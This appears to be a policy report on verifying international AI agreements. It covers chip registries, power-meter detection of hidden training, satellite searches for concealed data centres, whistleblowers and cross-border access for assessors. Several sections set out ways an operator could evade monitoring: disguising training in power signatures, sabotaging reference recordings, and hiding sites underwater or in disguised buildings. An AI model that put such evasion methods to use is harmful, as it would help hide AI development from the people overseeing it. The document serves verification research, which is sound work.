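Nuclear inspectors learned from failure that an accurate declaration can still be incomplete. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. If inspectors can account for only 480 of the 500 kilograms of uranium a plant received, the state has to explain the difference. The agreements apply to all of a state's nuclear material, but until the 1990s inspectors worked almost entirely at declared sites.

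Iraq had such an agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre without reporting any diversion of declared material. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that choose to adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also take swabs to detect enrichment, which leaves traces that are hard to clean away. Even so, Baker and colleagues note that the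 IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

An AI standard could adopt the broader declarations. If a developer had to declare its chip purchases, cloud contracts and research projects as well as its models, then to hide a project it would have to keep it out of several sets of records.

AI has no equivalent of the uranium that nuclear inspectors weigh. A trained model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. A developer can also move work between data centres or split it among several, and a finished training run leaves no residue for inspectors to swab.

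AI chips are the closest substitute, because they are physical, expensive and countable. They also come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But a chip that runs a harmless chatbot can later be used to train a dangerous model, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

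### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check both accuracy and completeness. They based the proposal on published research and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They used the interviews to catch errors and answer technical questions, so the judgements of readiness below are their own and not a survey of experts.

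| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Serious unsolved security problems; developers might have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Unfinished; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
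| Physical sensors | Meters measure signals such as power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Unfinished, but could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple and well precedented; effectiveness unclear |
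| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Well precedented and may need no cooperation; effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues concluded that the three layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expected determined cheats to get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. They treated satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because each is narrow in scope or can clearly be evaded.

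### Counting chips and accounting for their time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

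Scher and Thiergart's simplest method needs no new technology. Countries report where their AI chips are, and a registry records each chip's owner and location. Inspectors visit the reported sites and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Cameras and controls at the exits make it hard to remove chips between visits. They think inspectors could start counting in under a year, given the political will. New chips are fairly easy to add to the registry, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Finding the millions of chips that companies have already sold is harder.

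Chips could also report their locations by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since a longer delay implies a greater distance. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to develop. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another machine impersonate the chip.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips' time was used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. In a 30-day month, these chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the developer's records account for 6.5 million, 0.7 million are left over. At about 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, that is enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations. Whether this gap matters depends on the limit set for training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap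 and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements that would cap a training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The gap would be about as large as the lowest cap but only about a thousandth of the highest.

The records could be false. A trusted computer can test them by repeating random segments of a declared training run and comparing the results. This requires a data centre that both sides trust and access to the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Belfield describes a less intrusive test, in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that responds late may be busy with undeclared work.

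Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what chips can do, so that inspectors have less to check. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' text questions but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. The limits might also hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

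### Measuring power use

Chips report their own power use through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify the readings. In 2026, researchers tested how much they could learn from an outside meter.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip while it trained AI models, ran them or did unrelated work. Their software distinguished these activities with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no earlier recordings of. Training stands out because the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, which it doesn't do when only running the model.

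Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had no examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed small updates to a few weights with ordinary use, and the software detected it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the update itself raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, a serious drawback for a company in a race.

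Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing permitted work and built a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. However, an operator could sabotage the monitor by secretly training a model while the inspector made the reference recordings. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing false alarms that might have exposed the sabotage. Someone therefore has to control what the chip is doing during the recording, which is a good reason to have an assessor on site.

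It is harder to work out from power use how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what an operator could hide:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + S] / r_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use. S is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and r_hidden is the energy a hidden operation uses. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. An operator could do the declared work at the low end of the range, let the inspector assume the high end, and use the difference to run about two hidden operations for every declared one.

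The operator also needs spare time on the chip. Taking both limits into account, Kimpson and colleagues found that the hidden work could equal at most 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%. A power meter is therefore much more useful with good records than without them.

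Metering every chip would be a large undertaking, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole building. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. In simulations, the detection software caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more computing to get equally good results. However, other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

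These results come from individual chips and simulations, so they don't show how well the methods would work in a real data centre with thousands of chips. If they do work there, the obvious way to cheat would be to train somewhere without a meter.

### Finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden computing capacity is the weakest part of the proposed agreements. Epoch AI, a research group they cite, has located the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

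Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all of the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

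Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, even 10,000 H100s could perform that many in about two months. GPT-4 is far behind today's best models, but a hidden site of this size could also run or modify a copy of a much newer one.

Electricity records might reveal a site that satellites miss, because data centres use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some large hospitals do too, and inspectors would need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

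A site may be hardest to hide while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that heat from a working underwater site would probably be undetectable outside shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the shipyards and cable-laying vessels needed to build it. Underwater sites would also be hard to maintain, because many common repairs need a person on the spot. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the system had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as other industrial buildings.

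### Asking the people who would know

A hidden project needs people to build, run and pay for it, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be quite different, but a cheat can clearly make a report much less likely by keeping the group small and loyal. Doing so will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

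Whistleblowers can reveal that a declaration is incomplete only if they know what the company declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read parts of the declaration in confidence. They also propose anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors so that an employer can't easily cut off contact.

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to report one. An inspector could separately ask a technician which sites they maintain, an accountant which cloud companies the developer pays, and a researcher where their last experiment ran. If the researcher names a site the accountant has never heard of, the inspector can follow up on the discrepancy. Employees who coordinate their stories have to keep them consistent under questions they can't fully predict. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors and the developer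 can agree on the permitted topics in advance.

Small violations are harder to catch. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are mainly meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for months. A developer that lets a few staff use an untested version of a declared model might need far fewer, and the extra power use could fall within the meters' margin of error. Whistleblowers and interviews are also unlikely to be reliable, because few people need to know. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chips and network taps might work, but neither is ready.

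### What a company can agree to without its government

Most of this research assumes that the cheater is a state. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments spending billions of dollars to evade detection. A company acting alone has no intelligence service, depends on outside suppliers, and employs people who can leave for a competitor. Methods that are too weak against a state may therefore be good enough for a voluntary scheme.

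A developer can open its own sites, let assessors install meters, and share its purchasing and computing records. It can also authorise its chip suppliers and cloud providers to tell the assessor directly what they have sold or rented to it. Financial auditors use a similar method when they ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. This is probably the most useful check on whether a company's declaration is complete, because hidden computing power is expensive. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues cite, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, which is difficult to keep out of audited accounts. The check would miss chips bought through a company the assessor doesn't know about, so the developer should also have to declare its subsidiaries and joint ventures.

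The developer can let its staff report to the assessor despite their confidentiality agreements, and promise not to retaliate, but it can't protect them from prosecution if a government regards the information as secret. The Paris Call's confidential reporting channels could help, but the US government, which did not sign it, has made no such promise to the staff of American developers. Anyone can buy satellite images, although they rarely show which company is using a building or what its chips are doing.

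Other methods need governments, because a voluntary scheme can't track every chip from the factory, obtain electricity records for other companies' buildings, fly over a suspect site or order an intelligence agency to share what it knows. Tracking chips worldwide would require agreement between the states that make, export and host them. Inspectors would also need the host state's consent to enter. If that state is helping the developer hide a project, a company-level scheme has little chance of finding it.

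An assessor working for a voluntary scheme should therefore report on accuracy and completeness separately. The assessor might be able to confirm that the three declared data centres met the standard, but could usually say only that suppliers' records, accounts and interviews revealed no undeclared activity. The report should list the suppliers that replied and the staff the assessor was able to interview.

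## Sending assessors into another country

An assessor who wants to visit a foreign developer may need permission from a government as well as from the company. A state can pass laws that apply to foreign companies, such as those that sell in its market. But it may not exercise official powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. British officials, for example, can't search a data centre in Texas or seize its records without American consent.

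A voluntary assessment avoids much of this problem, because an assessor who comes by invitation and can't compel anyone is not clearly exercising official power. A private body such as METR, working under a contract, faces the least legal risk. Government assessors have to be more careful. In Switzerland, for example, Article 271 of the criminal code says that anyone who performs an official act for a foreign state without authorization can go to prison for up to three years, and the consent of the company they visit is no defence.

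### Why an invitation may not be enough

A host state can forbid a developer to show an assessor what it has agreed to show, even if the assessor is private and has a signed contract. Events in the United States in June 2026 showed how suddenly this can happen. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either version to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

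The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) takes no side on the technical question but objects that the government had no standard process for evaluating such a claim and no proportionate remedy. A foreign assessor could likewise lose permission overnight, with no established way to contest the decision.

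The legal basis of the order is doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a chatbot's users never see its code or weights, so it is hard to call their access a release.

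That argument would help an on-site assessor much less than an ordinary user. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights probably is a release. Letting an assessor read source code may be one too. The government has had no standing rule that lists model weights as controlled items since it rescinded one in May 2025, but it could send another letter. Managed access therefore has a legal as well as a commercial use, because it limits how much technology the assessor receives.

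Secrecy law may also obstruct foreign assessors. The American executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government early access to certain models, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified threshold determines which ones. If test results are also classified, an employee who showed them to a foreign assessor could commit a crime, even if the developer had agreed by contract to share them. Data law causes more routine problems. Records of AI agents' work can contain users' conversations and employees' names, and a European developer needs a legal basis for sending this personal data to an assessor outside the EU. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

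A government may not need any law. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that the government had begun to choose which organizations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. RUSI observes that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts, and that a company in dispute with the government has little leverage to refuse.

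### How Britain lost access and got it back

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release. It depends on developers' goodwill, which it mostly had for three years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

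Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and offered it only to American organizations. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received the model, the first time Anthropic had excluded it from pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the story, reports that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this but could not confirm it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

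On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

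It is less certain that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated the connection as fact. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. In its launch announcement, the company had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. The official's description of the policy also appears to conflict with the British test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

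The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, and attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Rozen reported for Reuters that neither the two companies nor Trump's spokespeople immediately answered questions about the reversal. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would be able to test the latest models before release, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

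The press reports describe a request, and nobody has pointed to a legal order behind it. Britain is a close American ally and has what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government AI testing body, but a minister still had to lobby to recover access that two companies had been willing to give. A less influential country would probably find it harder to get permission to inspect the developers' premises.

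### What the EU can demand from abroad

The European Union has legal powers over foreign developers that Britain lacks. The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office, as Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains. Three articles contain the main powers:

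- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the interface that customers' software uses or through other technical means, including access to source code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.
- Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

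A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and can shut a company out of the EU market.

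None of the three articles gives the Commission a right to enter a developer's premises, whereas EU competition law expressly lets its inspectors enter companies' offices within the EU. The draft of the detailed rules for Article 92 came closest to a right of entry. CMS reports that it would have let the Commission require access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, the computers that run the model. Evaluators could examine much of that infrastructure over a secure connection. Even with an explicit inspection power, Commission officials would need American consent to use it in California.

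The Commission could still obtain much of what an on-site assessor wants, because a developer that values its European customers has a strong reason to cooperate. But if the Commission demanded source code that the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to show to foreigners, the company would have to break one of the two laws or negotiate a way out. RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. An assessor without the power to impose fines may therefore get more access.

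### Hungary's proposal to place teams inside developers

Hungary wants the EU to place experts inside frontier AI companies. It proposed this in an informal paper in October 2026, and its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. The paper proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join developers' work while a model is still being built and tested. The experts would assess risks and could slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

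Hungary wants evaluators whom governments have vetted and given security clearance in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. This would remove one cause of delay when an assessor has to get into a building quickly. However, a European clearance doesn't oblige the American government to trust its holder.

The power to stop a model is harder to arrange because it is an official power, and the host state would have to agree to its use. The EU could legislate for Mistral, which is based in Paris, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Tanács has said companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that he wants the EU to initiate an international agreement. Such an agreement is probably the only way to get the whole proposal. Teams that could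 only observe and report could start sooner under contracts with developers, especially at Anthropic, which has already promised to admit outside evaluators on a continuing basis.

### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audits

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for sending assessors into a country that doesn't want them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers that record the auditors' evidence, and interview the staff. They judge whether the evidence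 supported the auditors' opinion.

The PCAOB has inspected firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions, often jointly with the local regulator. Several friendly European states kept its inspectors out for years, partly because American law prevented the PCAOB from sharing confidential information with foreign regulators. Congress changed that law in 2010, and Britain signed a cooperation agreement in January 2011. A host state is more likely to admit foreign assessors if it can see what they find.

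China refused regular inspections for much longer. Its government treated them as a question of sovereignty and argued that working papers could contain state secrets. Under a 2013 memorandum the PCAOB could request papers for particular enforcement cases but could not carry out routine inspections. A revised Chinese securities law, in force from March 2020, then barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China. It also barred companies and individuals from sending documents about securities business abroad without permission. An audit firm in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by cooperating with the PCAOB.

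In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales. The scandal strengthened support in Congress for the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December. Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, then identifies the listed companies that use firms the PCAOB cannot inspect. If a company was identified three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares in the United States. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years.

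The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, and on 26 August 2022 it signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the protocol, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors could see complete working papers and interview anyone involved. The inspectors would receive the papers through Chinese officials, who would also attend the interviews. They could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them.

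The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting that it worked. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB concluded that it had complete access and withdrew its determinations, which reset the countdown to the trading ban.

The PCAOB published the results of its inspections in May 2023. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and in three of the four at PwC. In these seven audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which doesn't mean that the clients' accounts were false. Inspectors examined only eight audits and did not choose them at random, so the results can't establish how common the problem was. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the results unacceptable but said that first inspections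 in other countries had also found high rates of deficiencies. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total, after more than 1,000 staff shared answers to internal training tests.

Inspections continued in 2023 and 2024 without another determination against China. Access still depends on China's cooperation, and the PCAOB can make a new determination at any time if China stops cooperating. In May 2025 the House of Representatives also put the arrangement at risk by voting to abolish the PCAOB, which had signed the protocol, and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

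### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes deficiencies in particular audits without naming the clients. A separate part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning the systems that should prevent bad audits, such as training and internal review. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, those criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish them.

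The rule gives a firm a good reason to fix its problems, and it may make inspections easier for a host state to accept. But it can leave the public uninformed for a long time. The PCAOB completed its report on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte's American firm in May 2008. It published the quality-control criticisms in October 2011, more than three years later, after deciding that Deloitte had not done enough to address them.

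An AI standard would need a much shorter period. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a developer could replace the model that prompted a criticism several times in 12 months. A private repair period of perhaps 60 or 90 days makes more sense for problems that may outlast any one model, such as weak monitoring or careless security. This is especially true of security weaknesses, because publishing the details before the repair could help an attacker.

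### How far the comparison with auditing holds

The PCAOB asked for access for well over a decade, and probably got it because of the threat of a trading ban. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, 262 Chinese companies worth a total of $775 billion were listed on the main American exchanges in September 2022. A ban would have hurt those companies and their investors, which gave the Chinese government a reason to compromise even though the PCAOB had no power over it. A voluntary AI standard isn't backed by a similar ban. The EU could exclude a developer from its market, but only for breaking EU law.

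Even the ban did not bring every company under inspection. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their motives are uncertain, but the timing fits the suspicion that China preferred to remove some sensitive companies before letting inspectors in. An AI developer could similarly withdraw its most secret project from a voluntary scheme and keep the rest in.

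The audit working papers that the inspectors wanted to see were also much less dangerous than a frontier model. Working papers may contain state secrets, but a stolen copy of a model with its safeguards removed might be able to carry out a cyberattack. The host state may also use the same model for its own defence, which would give it a reason to keep foreigners from learning the model's weaknesses. The comparison holds fairly well for some of the other evidence an AI assessor needs, such as staff training records, logs of reviewed alerts and minutes of release decisions, because it is much closer to audit papers.

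The PCAOB also inspects auditors rather than their clients. Its staff read KPMG's records on a Chinese company and did not need to search the company's offices. The equivalent for AI would be a foreign inspector who examines the files of an assessor that had visited OpenAI. This would reveal fewer secrets than a second visit to OpenAI, but the inspector could catch only mistakes that were visible in the files.

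### Forms of entry that could work

The least intrusive option is for the host state's assessors to carry out the assessment while foreign observers watch. The American government already has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). American assessors could operate the systems while British observers watched from the same room. The observers would need to choose which records to check and be able to have tests repeated. Otherwise, they would see only what the host wanted to show. This arrangement suits the most sensitive checks, such as whether an outsider could copy a model's weights. Its weakness is that the host state may want its own companies to pass.

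In a joint team, assessors from both countries examine the same evidence and write the report together. The American and British institutes worked this way in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Other pairs of countries could build on agreements such as the one described in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Foreign assessors have much more influence in a joint team than they would as observers, and the host government knows exactly what they saw. The two sides should be free to publish separate conclusions if they disagree. Otherwise, the host could block an unwelcome finding by refusing to sign.

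Assessors can read documents and logs in a secure room like those that banks provide for inspectors. The room could be in a third country, much as the PCAOB read a mainland Chinese firm's papers in Hong Kong. But moving the room doesn't avoid export controls. Showing controlled technology to a British assessor may be a deemed export if the room is in California and an ordinary export if it is in London. A secure room is also a poor place to test live systems, because the assessor sees only what the developer has put there.

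An international scheme could instead employ assessors who are citizens of the host state. Anthropic could show source code to an American without making a deemed export, and the American could send abroad only the conclusion, for instance that the company met 38 of 40 requirements. Technical details in the report could still count as an export, so it would have to be written carefully. Other governments would also have to believe that the assessor could resist pressure at home. A second reviewer from another country might help convince them.

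A single visit could combine several of these forms. Suppose a British-led team assesses a developer in California. The whole team could interview staff and read the alert logs in a secure room. The American members could inspect the source code and test the protection of the weights, while the British members chose the samples and watched from where they could see the results but not the code.

The team should settle the legal questions before anyone travels. It needs the American government to confirm in writing who may see which items, and to grant any export licence this requires. The contract should specify who receives the report, which country's law governs the assessors' notes, and what happens if the government changes its mind partway through. In its 2021 determinations, the PCAOB attributed its lack of access to the positions of the Chinese authorities. When an AI developer's assessors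 can't carry out a check, they should likewise record whether the developer or its government prevented it. Otherwise a developer that was willing to give access would look the same as one that refused.

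## Accepting one country's assessment in another

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts another's assessments in place of its own. Its assessors may then not need to enter the other country, and developers would avoid repeated visits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* estimates that one narrow audit takes 150 hours of a developer's staff time. At that rate, separate audits for ten governments would take 1,500 hours.

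Governments can recognise three different things, and each requires more trust than the one before:

- **A test result.** Japan accepts a British measurement that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a pathogen, but decides for itself whether 98% is enough.
- **A certificate.** Japan also accepts the British assessor's judgement that the developer met the standard.
- **A system of oversight.** Japan accepts that Britain supervises its developers properly, and doesn't look at individual companies.

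### From the standard to acceptance abroad

Before a Japanese ministry can rely on a British assessor's certification of a developer's London office, both countries need to use the same standard. The best-established body for writing AI standards is a joint committee of two private organizations, ISO and IEC, in which each national delegation has an equal vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the process is slow and that ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a workable standard would probably keep the tests and pass marks in an annex that experts could update much more often.

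The ministry also needs to know that the assessor is competent and independent. An accreditation body confirms this. Britain's accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, reads an assessor's procedures and past files, checks its staff's qualifications, and watches it carry out an audit.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. In a peer evaluation, usually every four years, a team from several countries reviews a body's work and watches its staff carry out an assessment. Bodies that pass can join an international arrangement whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. ILAC ran the arrangement for laboratories and the IAF ran the one for certifiers until the two organizations merged at the start of 2026.

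The Japanese ministry still has to decide whether to accept the certificate. The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies but not their governments, so acceptance requires a law, a contract or an agreement between the two states.

Everyone above the assessor in this chain mainly checks procedure, so they are unlikely to notice if the assessor follows its procedure carefully but asks the wrong questions. Some problems of entry also remain. An accreditation body needs a frontier developer's permission to watch an assessor at work there, and a foreign peer evaluator who comes along may need an export licence.

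### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

This chain already works for one AI standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organization uses to control its AI work. The organization must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It can leave out any of the standard's listed controls if it justifies doing so. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate.

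The certificate shows that an accredited outsider checked these routines and found them in use. It reveals very little about a particular frontier model, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Each developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. The certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, which might leave out models that only staff use.

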